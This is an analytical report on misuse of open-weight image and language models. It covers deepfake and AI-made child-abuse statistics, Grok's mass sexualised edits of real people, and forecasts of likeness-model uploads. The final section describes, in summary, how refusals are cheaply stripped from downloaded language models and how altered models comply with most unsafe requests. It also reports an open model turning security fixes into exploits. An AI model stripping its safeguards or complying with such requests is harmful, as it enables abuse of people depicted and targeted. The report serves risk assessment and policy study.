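Traffic to nudification and deepfake pornography sites doesn't show how many pictures people made or what software they used. Graphika's count of visitors to nudification sites covers only September 2023, so it can't show growth. Hawkins and colleagues mention one deepfake pornography site with up to 17 million hits a month, but a hit may be someone watching an old video.

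### Did AI-made child abuse material rise by 14% or by 154%?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find child sexual abuse material and get it taken down. It has tracked AI-made material since early 2023. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. The growth since 2024 depends heavily on the unit:

| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
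|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | Up 265-fold |
| Images alone | About 7,030 | About 4,590 | Down 35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

The 14% comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, and the number of reports comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 totals and the figures for images alone are calculated from the others. IWF describes the growth as exponential, which fits the videos, but the number of images fell by about a third.

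*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. That is a steep rise, but from a low year, since the count had fallen between 2024 and 2025. The total for the first half of 2026 is still below the total for all of 2024, though if the pace holds, the full year will end at nearly double the 2024 number.

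The counts in this series are likely to swing widely. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of pictures of one child, so an analyst who finds one set can add hundreds of images to the count in a day. The counts also depend on how many analysts there are and where they look. AI-made material is still a small part of the abuse material IWF handles.

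The rise in videos is too large to be explained by how IWF searched, and its timing fits the spread of open video models such as Wan. But IWF's figures don't identify the software used, so the link to open models is inferred from what people use elsewhere. IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

Reports made by children are a smaller series than file counts, but they come closer to counting victims because each one comes from a child with a complaint. British children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these pictures may be ordinary photo edits,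 and more children may have learned that the service exists.

### The 1.5 million reports of 2025

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, where companies and the public in the United States report suspected child exploitation. Reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These numbers have strongly influenced public debate, but most of the 2025 increase came from one company checking its training data.

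Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how reports labelled "Generative AI" came to be mistaken for reports of AI-made images. The reporting form has a single box with that label. One company may tick it because a user generated an abusive picture, and another because it found an old photograph among the pictures it had collected to train a model. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. News coverage presented the total as a surge in AI-made images, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made material.

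Amazon compared its training data with a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the company said about 99.97% of its reports came from scanning data it had obtained from outside the company. Amazon also said it had set a deliberately loose matching threshold, which produced many false positives, so an unknown number of the reports involved no abuse material.

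NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole year:

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users who gave an AI tool an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
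| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | More than 3,000 |

Without Amazon, the listed types add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. The true increase could be larger, because some of the 2024 reports may also have been training-data scans. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year, which would be almost half of the 67,000 if every one had the box ticked. But companies may simply have started looking harder. Only about 37,000 of the 2025 reports clearly describe someone making, trying to make or possessing AI abuse material, and there is no matching figure for 2024.

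The series has a deeper problem as a measure of abuse from open models, because it mostly reflects how carefully closed services watch their users. Amazon and OpenAI, which both run AI systems on their own servers, together filed 94% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. When someone uses a downloaded model at home, no operator sees the request, and a report follows only if the picture turns up on a website. The website may then fail to recognise it as AI-made. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had flagged only about 11,000.

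### What marginal risk means here

People clearly use open models for a lot of abuse, but a developer deciding whether to publish one needs to know how much would happen without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Their six steps for assessing it are to name the threat, estimate how large it is without open models, identify the defences that already exist, gather evidence of what open models add, judge how hard the added harm is to defend against, and state the assumptions.

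Open image models pose several threats, because the people who misuse them have different alternatives. Some trade fakes of celebrities, others want a fake picture of a classmate or colleague, and a third group makes child abuse material and has strong reasons to hide.

Before 2022, a small number of skilled producers made most sexual fakes. The existing defences were weak. In an audit of X, researchers reported images as non-consensual nudity and none were removed within three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. In addition to the laws on publishing such pictures, the UK government introduced an offence in 2025 that covers making or possessing a model designed to generate child abuse images.

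There is strong evidence that open models added a great deal of abuse in the first two years after Stable Diffusion's release. Closed generators such as DALL-E 2 blocked most abusive requests, while app companies could build on open weights for free and hobbyists could train them on a person's face. The comparison is harder after 2025 because a closed model began to comply with such requests.

### Grok's eleven days

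xAI, the company behind Grok, rolled out image editing on X in December 2025. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out what this saved the abuser. Previously someone had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the picture and then publish it somewhere else. On X these had become a single step, in front of an audience that often included the victim.

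The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. That is about 270,000 a day. A separate 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January came to 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day, which was 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined. The two estimates use different periods and definitions, but differ by less than a factor of two.

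By comparison, the 4chan board produced about 590 sexual fakes a day a few weeks later. The two counts aren't equivalent, because many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear or see-through clothing, while the 4chan study counted only explicit material. X also has a far larger audience. Even if only one in a hundred of Grok's pictures had been explicit, Grok would have produced more than four times as many explicit fakes as the board.

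By the time people used Grok to make abusive images, open models had been free to download for more than three years and nudification websites were cheap. Those people either hadn't known about the existing tools or hadn't bothered with them. Demand was evidently much larger than open models had been meeting, and most of it appeared only when people could request an image in a reply.

#### After the restrictions

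X announced Grok's limit to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and its block on revealing edits of real people on 14 January. Fontana and colleagues then measured the abuse that remained. X had refused their application for research data, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March, collecting about 2 million conversations.

Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of those conversations. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 possible cases in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images were still online. Excluding the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

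The missing images could affect the result, since X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. If all 1,436 missing conversations had been abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the problem had shrunk, because they have no sample from before the restrictions. The share may have stayed the same, but the volume almost certainly fell. Their sample contained about 55,000 conversations a day, of which 41 were confirmed cases. At that rate, for Grok to have been making 270,000 such images a day, X would have needed about 360 million public Grok conversations daily at one image per conversation, or 36 million at ten. Neither the sample nor this calculation covers private use of Grok's app and website.

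The remaining confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If the January limit was working, these users were paying subscribers, and X could have banned them. The target appeared to be a woman in 81% of the cases, and the study classed 23% of targets as private individuals. The second figure is uncertain because the classifier got a target's public role right only 52% of the time. The researchers regard 23% as a conservative estimate, but with a classifier that weak, the true share could be higher or lower.

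### How much would have happened anyway?

Suppose open models made a share a of the pictures in some place, and a fraction w of those pictures would have existed anyway because their makers would have used something else. The share that open models added is then

a × (1 − w)

For the 4chan board, a is about 0.58. If w, the share of makers who would have found another tool, is one fifth, open models added 46% of the pictures. If w is four fifths, they added 12%. Because nobody has measured w, much of the disagreement about open models is about its value.

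Those who see open weights as the main cause can point out that many of the apparent alternatives depend on open weights themselves. If a nudification website runs Stable Diffusion, for example, its customers are still relying on an open model. They can also point out that the wave of likeness models began only once people had weights they could train, and that video fakes became common on the 4chan board and in the IWF's records after developers published strong video models. Finally, xAI could restrict Grok after release, which developers of open-weight models cannot do with theirs.

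The opposing argument is that open weights matter little, because someone who wants to undress a colleague in a photo will use whatever tool is nearest, and it makes little difference to the victim whether the tool's weights are public. The argument rests on Grok and the hosted tools that AI Forensics tested, where the abuse came through websites whose operators could have checked the requests and mostly didn't. The large response to Grok is good evidence that people use the nearest tool, but weaker evidence that open weights don't matter, because X was an exception. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse plain requests of this kind, and if every closed service did so, w would be low again and open models would account for most of the remaining abuse.

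The answer also differs between groups of abusers. For people who target someone they know, w has probably risen a great deal since 2023, so one more open image model now adds less abuse than Stable Diffusion did. Lax hosting is the larger problem for this group. People who trade celebrity fakes still depend on open models to make explicit scenes and to keep a likeness consistent across pictures, although Grok's users targeted celebrities too.

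For child abuse material, w is probably lowest, so open weights probably add the most harm there. Hosted services watch for this material, as tens of thousands of reports about their users' attempts show, and offenders who know this have good reason to prefer a model that runs offline. This fits the popularity of altered copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the dark-web communities that the Partnership on AI described. Official statistics are also least able to record this harm, because no company sees what a downloaded copy produces.

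## How can misuse of the next image release be forecast?

Past releases give a rough idea of how soon people will publish likeness models for a new open image model, and how many they will publish in the first year. Nobody can yet forecast how much abuse the new model will add, because nobody has measured how many abusers would otherwise have used another tool.

### Four quantities

The lag is the time from the release to the first likeness model. N(t) is the number of derivatives of every kind that people upload in month t, and s(t) is the fraction of them that are likeness models. Adding up the months gives the total number of likeness models after T months:

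M(T) = N(1)s(1) + N(2)s(2) + … + N(T)s(T)

If people upload 1,000 derivatives in the first month and 1,200 in the second, and 20% of them depict real people, M(2) is 440. Multiplying M by the average number of downloads per likeness model gives their total downloads.

N(t) has to include models that a site later deletes. Otherwise a site that deletes quickly would seem to have had few uploads.

### Two curves for the uploads

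Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the best-known curve for the spread of a new product in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers have it. In monthly steps, and with uploads in place of purchases, the curve is

N(t) = [p + q × C(t − 1)/K] × [K − C(t − 1)]

K is the number of derivatives people will ever upload, and C(t − 1) is the number they had uploaded by the end of the previous month. The second bracket is therefore the number still to come. The first bracket is the fraction of those that people upload this month. It starts at p and rises with imitation, at a speed set by q.

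Bass tested the curve on past sales of eleven consumer durables, and it matched the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, describes the same pattern in many products and countries. Evidence from AI is thin, and according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), few researchers have built formal models of how AI spreads. One team applied Bass's curve to American AI patents and found that different fields of AI had quite different life cycles.

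The curve also assumes that each person buys once, but the average uploader of likeness models on Civitai had made 12. K is therefore a number of files and can't be worked out from the number of people.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, fitted a different curve to counts of derivatives. They borrowed it from *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013), in which the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and two colleagues modelled how a paper collects citations. Citations tend to come quickly at first and then tail off, and Bhandari and colleagues expected derivatives to do the same. Their formula for the total after t months is

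c(t) = exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The number λ sets the eventual total, μ sets how soon growth comes, and σ sets how long it lasts.

SDXL, released in July 2023, is the only image generator among the 50 models in their results table. Its fitted values are λ = 16.9, μ ≈ 0 and σ = 7.83. After one month, ln t is 0 and Φ is 0.5, so the curve gives e^8.45 − 1, or about 4,700 derivatives. It gives about 38,000 after a year and 53,000 after 18 months. The curve probably runs too high, since Hawkins and colleagues put the number of text-to-image models of all kinds on Hugging Face at a little over 50,000 at about that time. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches 22 million, an implausibly large number.

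#### How well did the citation curve fit?

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the curve fits most models well, but the fitting failed for 10 of the 50. Their table lists the same three values for all 10, which look like the software's starting guesses. The researchers attribute the failures to irregular growth. A simpler explanation is that all 10 models came out between July and September 2024, so each had at most seven months of data. Another 10 have a λ above 30,000, which implies an eventual total with more than 10,000 digits. The curve can follow known data points, but it did worst on young models, which are the ones a forecaster cares about.

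The researchers didn't test whether the earlier months of derivative counts could be used to predict the later ones. They did make one download forecast, using 20 days of data to predict that the language model DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is about 520 million a month, roughly 100 times the combined monthly downloads of the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face.

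Researchers have also disputed how well the original curve predicts citations. *Science of science* (2022) describes a 2014 reply reporting that a naive prediction was more accurate, and a rebuttal from Barabási's team. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) tested four models on 4,669 papers, fitting each to the first ten years of citations. Barabási's model was the most consistent, but the naive prediction did equally well on one class of papers, and all the models failed badly in the long run on another.

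On release day there is no data to fit. According to *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, fitting Bass's curve takes at least four observations, and until then a forecaster has to reason from similar products. Bass's curve is more convenient for this, because a forecaster can get a rough idea of K from past releases.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a photorealistic text-to-image model with 20 billion weights. The developer says it filtered nudity from the training data but doesn't give the filter's threshold. Civitai still bans models of real people.

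Three past releases suggest values for K. Kamachee and colleagues found about 113,000 derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x and about 47,000 of SDXL listed on Civitai, two to three years after those models came out. Hawkins and colleagues found 3,072 Flux LoRAs on Civitai after five months. The curve below reaches 16% of K in that time, so Flux would give a low value of about 19,000.

No published data series is good enough to estimate p and q. Setting p = 0.03 and q = 0.08 produces a quick start, like that of Flux, followed by slow growth. With these values, people upload 3% of K in the first month, 20% within six months and 42% within a year.

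For K = 47,000, monthly uploads begin at about 1,400 and never exceed 1,800. Total uploads therefore grow in nearly a straight line over the first year, and assuming a constant 1,600 a month would give almost the same forecast. The forecast depends far more on the choice of K than on the choice of curve.

The likeness share was about 15% across Civitai before the ban and 35% in the Flux sample. For a photorealistic model, 25% is a reasonable middle value, because such a model is more like Flux but the Flux sample probably overstates the share. The share for the whole site hardly changed during 2024, so s(t) can stay constant.

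Three further adjustments multiply the result:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual derivatives, K | 19,000 | 47,000 | 113,000 | Evidence: Flux, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.x |
| Likeness share | 15% | 25% | 35% | Evidence at both ends, judgement in the middle |
| Filtered training data | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1 | Mostly judgement |
| Hardware needs | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1 | Judgement |
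| Hosting-site rules | × 0.03 | × 0.1 | × 0.3 | Evidence for low and central, judgement for high |

The 0.5 for filtering comes from Stable Diffusion 2, whose NSFW share of derivatives was half that of version 1. That comparison covers sexual models in general. Someone who trains a likeness model adds the face themselves, so filtering should reduce the number of likeness models by less, and may not reduce it at all.

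The only useful evidence on hardware is that likeness uploads rose even though Flux has about 14 times as many weights as Stable Diffusion 1.x. Training a LoRA for a model with 20 billion weights would take 20 to 40 gigabytes of graphics memory plus working space, which is more than most home cards have. Renting a larger card costs only a few dollars, so the central estimate for hardware's effect is a mild reduction.

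The evidence on hosting rules is better but indirect. After Civitai's ban, about a tenth of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face, which gives the central value. The low value is the 935 likeness models that Wang and colleagues found in 2026, divided by the 34,439 on Civitai before the ban. The high value assumes that another large site takes over hosting likeness models. The central and low values are based on models that survived or could be found, and are used here as proxies for the rate of new uploads. Civitai's record on child abuse models also suggests that screening uploads works. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload such models, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there advertised as making photorealistic pictures of minors.

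Multiplying the central values gives 47,000 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 752 likeness models over the release's lifetime. Based on the curve, 42% of them, about 320, would appear in the first year.

Multiplying all the low values together would give only 9 in the first year, and all the high values about 5,000. Both are too extreme, because five independent inputs are unlikely to be low or high together. For independent errors, a better method is to write each low value as a ratio r to its central value and combine the ratios as

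exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln r₅)²])

This makes the low case 5.6 times smaller than the central one and, by the same method, the high case 4.4 times larger.

| | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All derivatives, central | 1,400 | 9,400 | 19,900 |
| Likeness models under Civitai's 2024 rules, no adjustments | 350 | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| Likeness models, low | 4 | 27 | 57 |
| Likeness models, central | 23 | 150 | 320 |
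| Likeness models, high | 100 | 660 | 1,400 |

If each input has about a 10% chance of falling below its low value and the same chance of exceeding its high value, the total does too. At the old Civitai average of 430 downloads per likeness model, the central case would eventually lead to about 140,000 downloads, compared with 2.1 million under the 2024 rules. The real number could be lower because people struggle to find models that uploaders have disguised.

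Hosting rules account for about half of the uncertainty in the total, and K for about a third. A forecaster can therefore improve the estimate much more by working out what the sites will allow than by refining the shape of the curve.

The table also applies only if the model catches on, and most don't. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models on Hugging Face, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions. A heavily publicised image model is much more likely to catch on, but Stable Diffusion 2 was heavily publicised and had only about 1,100 derivatives.

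A few days seems like the right forecast for the lag between release and misuse. The lag was 10 to 14 weeks for Stable Diffusion, because the methods and sites were still new, and a few weeks at most for Flux.

#### A test on Flux

A forecaster could have applied this method to Flux in July 2024, before its release, when there was no ban and the site-wide likeness share was 15%. Even with SDXL's later total of 47,000, which the forecaster could not have known, the method would have predicted about 1,150 likeness models in the first five months. Hawkins and colleagues identified 1,085 from the names and descriptions in their sample, but the real number may have been as high as 7,500 if Flux caused the whole jump in uploads. The forecast would therefore probably have been too low, perhaps by several times, mainly because it assumed that people would use a much more realistic model for the same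 mix of purposes.

### What people expected in 2022

Stability AI and its critics argued publicly about Stable Diffusion in the weeks after its release, so their expectations are on record. Those expectations are difficult to check for accuracy because nobody gave a number or a date.

Stability AI wrote that it hoped people would use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner". Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, evidently expected that some would not. Sifted quotes him as saying that a percentage of people are "simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". According to Taipei Times (2022), he answered objections by saying that fake images would spread anyway and that people's sensibilities would have to adjust.

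Mostaque was right that the worst users were a minority, but he did not mention that a small percentage could supply a great many others. By the end of 2024, fewer than 3,000 accounts had uploaded a likeness model to Civitai, yet their models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. There is also little sign that sensibilities have adjusted in a way that helps the people depicted, since British children reported more suspected fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

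He made a more specific prediction that December, when users complained about Stable Diffusion 2's filter. He told Mercury that anyone could train the model on their own data. At the time, a group called Unstable Diffusion was trying to raise $25 million to train a model on 75 million NSFW images. But most users stayed with version 1, so people's ability to retrain a model was a poor predictor of whether they would.

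Casper, Christoffersen and Yew made the most detailed forecast among the critics in 2022. They expected targeted sexual images to become steadily easier to make, because models would improve and simple graphical programs would replace typed commands. They pointed to DreamBooth and noted that text-to-video models were beginning to arrive. They were right, although open video models good enough for widespread abuse took more than two years to appear. Casper later co-wrote the study of video models with Kamachee, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier view.

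They were less prepared for abuse through closed models. They praised OpenAI's controls on DALL-E 2 and blamed its publications mainly for helping others copy the model. The largest outbreak of abuse so far came from Grok, whose operator could have refused the requests. Controls like those they recommended would have stopped much of it, but the abuse didn't require an open model.

Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, asked the White House in September 2022 to consider export controls on open image models. In her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she wrote that it was "plausible and probable" that people had already made pornographic images of real minors, and that the extent was unknowable because the model was open. Investigators later found many such images, but official statistics still can't capture what people make at home.

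Ryan Khurana, who worked for a generative AI company, replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that the law should punish people who misuse a tool after the fact, and that the same technology could detect and remove illegal images. Both have happened slowly and only in part. The United States had no federal law against publishing nonconsensual AI-made sexual images until May 2025. Kamachee and colleagues cite dozens of arrests in early 2025 connected to an international community with hundreds of members that shared AI-made child abuse material. Detection tools exist, but very few of the apps that AI Forensics audited on Hugging Face used them.

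The critics forecast the direction of events better than Stability AI did. Neither side foresaw how much would depend on hosting sites and payment companies, perhaps because Civitai didn't exist yet.

### Would the image record have predicted Wan?

Alibaba (2025) announced its open video models, Wan 2.1, on 26 February 2025. According to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*, hobbyists who make AI pornography had adopted them within about 24 hours. A user of a Telegram channel for non-consensual material wrote that the first LoRA had appeared a day after the release. That LoRA was for a sexual act and didn't depict a particular person. The same users were already working with Tencent's Hunyuan, an open video model from the previous December.

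A forecaster using only the record of image models would have predicted the speed roughly correctly, because the lag between release and misuse had already shrunk with Flux, and the tools and communities were in place. The forecaster could also have expected misuse to be concentrated in a few model families, as it is with image models.

A forecaster who relied heavily on Stable Diffusion 2 would have expected much less sexual use of Wan than there was, because Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data too.

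A count of likeness models would also have missed much of the harm. Two of the four Wan files Alibaba released turn a picture into a video, so their users don't need a likeness model. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes a similar problem with video generators that lack basic safeguards.

The image record also could not have shown in advance that Wan would be the video model that was widely misused. Two of the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues compared accounted for most of the sexual results on Reddit, so applying the image record to all ten would have overestimated misuse for at least eight. No one has published monthly counts of Wan derivatives, so a forecast of their number can't be checked.

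### What breaks the forecast

The forecast relies on only four image releases, three successful and one failed, and the most popular had 100 times as many derivatives as the least popular. Four cases are too few to estimate how likely a release with even more derivatives is. All four also came out within two years of one another, before any large site banned likeness models.

Deletions distort the count unless someone saves the records as they appear. In 2025, Civitai changed its rules and removed its likeness models within days, and a similar change during a forecast period would make any earlier estimate useless. New laws could do the same by making developers too afraid of lawsuits to publish weights. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

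Image-editing models pose the most serious problem, because M(T) could be zero even when the abuse is enormous. Forecasts for these models should estimate how many hosted tools comply, as in the third question below.

Private sharing also makes misuse harder to forecast. If a ban moves people from public sites into private groups, the number of models in use can be much higher than even an accurate forecast of public uploads.

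### Three forecasting questions

Forecasters could learn more from the next release if they agreed in advance on what to count. The three questions below apply to the first open-weight image model that reaches 100,000 downloads on Hugging Face within 30 days of its release. Flux had more than a million downloads a month, so this threshold is low, but it should exclude most releases that few people adopt.

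A common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One release gives little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the questions should stay the same for later releases.

#### Will a likeness model appear within 14 days?

The forecast period starts when the public can first download the weights, even through a leak, because people were misusing Stable Diffusion five days before its official release, according to the AI Incident Database. Researchers save the records of new derivatives on Civitai and Hugging Face every day. A derivative counts as misuse if two people, working separately, both judge from its name, description and sample pictures that it depicts an identifiable real person, and the record contains no evidence of consent.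 They generate no images.

The low case in the worked example has 4 likeness models in the first month, or about 2 in 14 days. If uploads arrive at random, the chance of none in 14 days is e⁻², or about 14%, and it would be far smaller in the central case. Some uploads could be disguised and go undetected, so 90% is a sensible forecast that at least one will be found in that time.

#### How many likeness models will people upload in six months?

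The count covers the same two sites and daily records, including models that a site has since deleted. It excludes duplicates, identified by each file's digital fingerprint. If there are too many new derivatives to check by hand, the two people label a random sample of 1,000 and estimate the total from it. The possible answers are fewer than 50, 50 to 199, 200 to 999, and 1,000 or more.

The worked example implies chances of about 20%, 40%, 35% and 5%. Moving a few percentage points to the top band would be wise, because a new site that accepts likeness models would change the total more than any other factor in the forecast.

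#### Will most hosted tools undress a person in a photograph?

This question applies only if the model can edit pictures. Six months after the release, an organisation with legal clearance takes the ten most-liked Hugging Face Spaces that run the model or a derivative. It gives each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed adult and asks it once, in plain words, to remove the clothes. The answer is yes if at least six do so, and the question is void if fewer than ten such Spaces exist.

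Seven of nine models complied in AI Forensics' test in June 2026. A forecaster with no prior view of the compliance rate should infer from that result alone about an 83% chance that at least six of the next ten will comply. Hugging Face has since faced questions from Congress, and researchers have shown that a site could test Spaces automatically, so about 70% seems fair. A much lower forecast would need evidence that Hugging Face has started removing the tools that fail.

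## Does the pattern carry over to other open-weight models?

Developers also publish the weights of language models, which write text and code, and some of which can work as agents, running other software to finish a task such as repairing a program. Before release, most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads a model can alter it until it stops refusing. These "uncensored" models are the closest equivalent of misuse derivatives, though some people want them for lawful purposes, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

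People make and copy uncensored models in much the same way as likeness models, but the record of image models is a weaker guide to how much harm will follow. This is because a sexual fake does harm as soon as someone shares it, while someone usually has to act on text or code before it hurts anyone.

### A tenth as many models

10a Labs's *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports 3,471 original uncensored language models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Civitai's users uploaded ten times as many likeness models in an equally long period. The lower count doesn't mean uncensored language models get less use, because the same model can serve everyone who wants one, as with a general sexual image model.

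Other users had repackaged the originals 8,164 times, mostly by compressing them to run on home computers. Broader searches produced different totals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models by March 2025, about three quarters of them compressed copies. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories marked with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay".

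The alterations make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj found that 20 altered models complied with 80% of such requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models. In a similar test, Lin and colleagues found rates of 69% for altered models and 23% for unaltered ones. Neither test measured whether the answers would help a criminal.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, compared with about 430 for a likeness model on Civitai. Part of the gap exists because their collection includes general-purpose models that developers had published without safeguards. Seven of these account for about 40% of the downloads, and without those seven the average is about 9,200.

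The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, according to Lin and colleagues. These seem to be monthly figures. If the number had risen by the same amount each month, the total over those two years would have been about 11,000, which is close to the actual total. Growth by the same percentage each month would have produced about 6,800.

By 10a Labs' count, makers published about 89 originals a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The jump followed the release of a free program that automated the work. Makers published 132 models with it in November 2025 alone, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Uploads of likeness models had also jumped in August 2024, but probably because of a better base model rather than an easier tool. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier months would not have predicted either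 jump.

None of these studies measures the lag between a base model's release and its first uncensored version. Lin and colleagues date the earliest uncensored models to 2 March 2022, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) explains that Hugging Face gave older models a single creation date when it began recording those dates. Removing safeguards takes so little time and money that an uncensored version of a popular model could easily appear within days. Sokhansanj cites one team that stripped most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and another that did much the same to Meta's Llama 2 in about an hour on a home graphics card.

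Copying is far more concentrated than the making of originals, and three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies. 10a Labs therefore regards the copying accounts as the tightest bottleneck in the supply. The counts support this, but such accounts are probably easy to replace because much of the copying is automatic. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of its models are still available.

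Downloads are concentrated too. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers received over 60% of downloads and the top 20 (presumably 20%) received nearly 86%. This is normal for Hugging Face, where Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads.

### What speeds misuse up or slows it down

The spread of misuse depends on how many people want it and how easily they can get it. Language models differ from image models on both counts:

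| Factor | Language models compared with image models | Effect on the spread of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Large for uncensored chat, much smaller for hacking or weapons | Slower for the worst uses |
| Skill beyond the model | High, but falling for hacking | Slower |
| Hardware | The strongest models need over 100 times as much memory | Slower |
| Fine-tuning | Cheap to remove refusals, expensive to add skills | Faster for refusals, slower for skills |
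| Hosting | Easy to download, few ready-made online tools | Faster for hobbyists, slower for casual users |
| Closed alternatives | Stronger, and usually guarded | Slower |

10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use uncensored language models. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 6% were for sexual role-play or stories. The researchers classed a quarter of the projects as openly malicious, though nobody checked the automatic labels by hand. Wang and colleagues found several projects that pair an uncensored language model with a sexual image model for role-play, and in at least one the characters were minors.

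Evidence of demand for the most dangerous uses is anecdotal, because developers can't see what people ask a model running on their own computers. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an uncensored model. Surely far fewer people want help with a bombing than want a sexual picture of someone they know.

Hacking and building biological weapons also take more than a model. Someone who wants a fake nude has it once the software finishes. A hacker still has to choose a target, get in and avoid being caught, and a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work. AI agents are taking over some of the hacker's work. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on the open model GLM 5.3. The model turned published security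 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000.

The strongest open models are too large for a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights for the Chinese company's newest open model, more than 200 times as many as Flux.1 has. At one byte per weight, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 117 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Renting those cards at $1 an hour each would cost $117 an hour, which a criminal group could afford but most hobbyists would not pay for long.

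Hobbyists mostly alter much smaller models. About 41% of the altered models in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion weights. Sokhansanj left image generators out of his study partly because they are much smaller than language models, so people run and alter them at home far more often.

Fine-tuning a language model only to remove refusals takes little work because the model already has the knowledge. Adding a skill it lacks takes much more. A likeness LoRA only has to add one face to a model that can already draw people, whereas hacking requires many separate skills.

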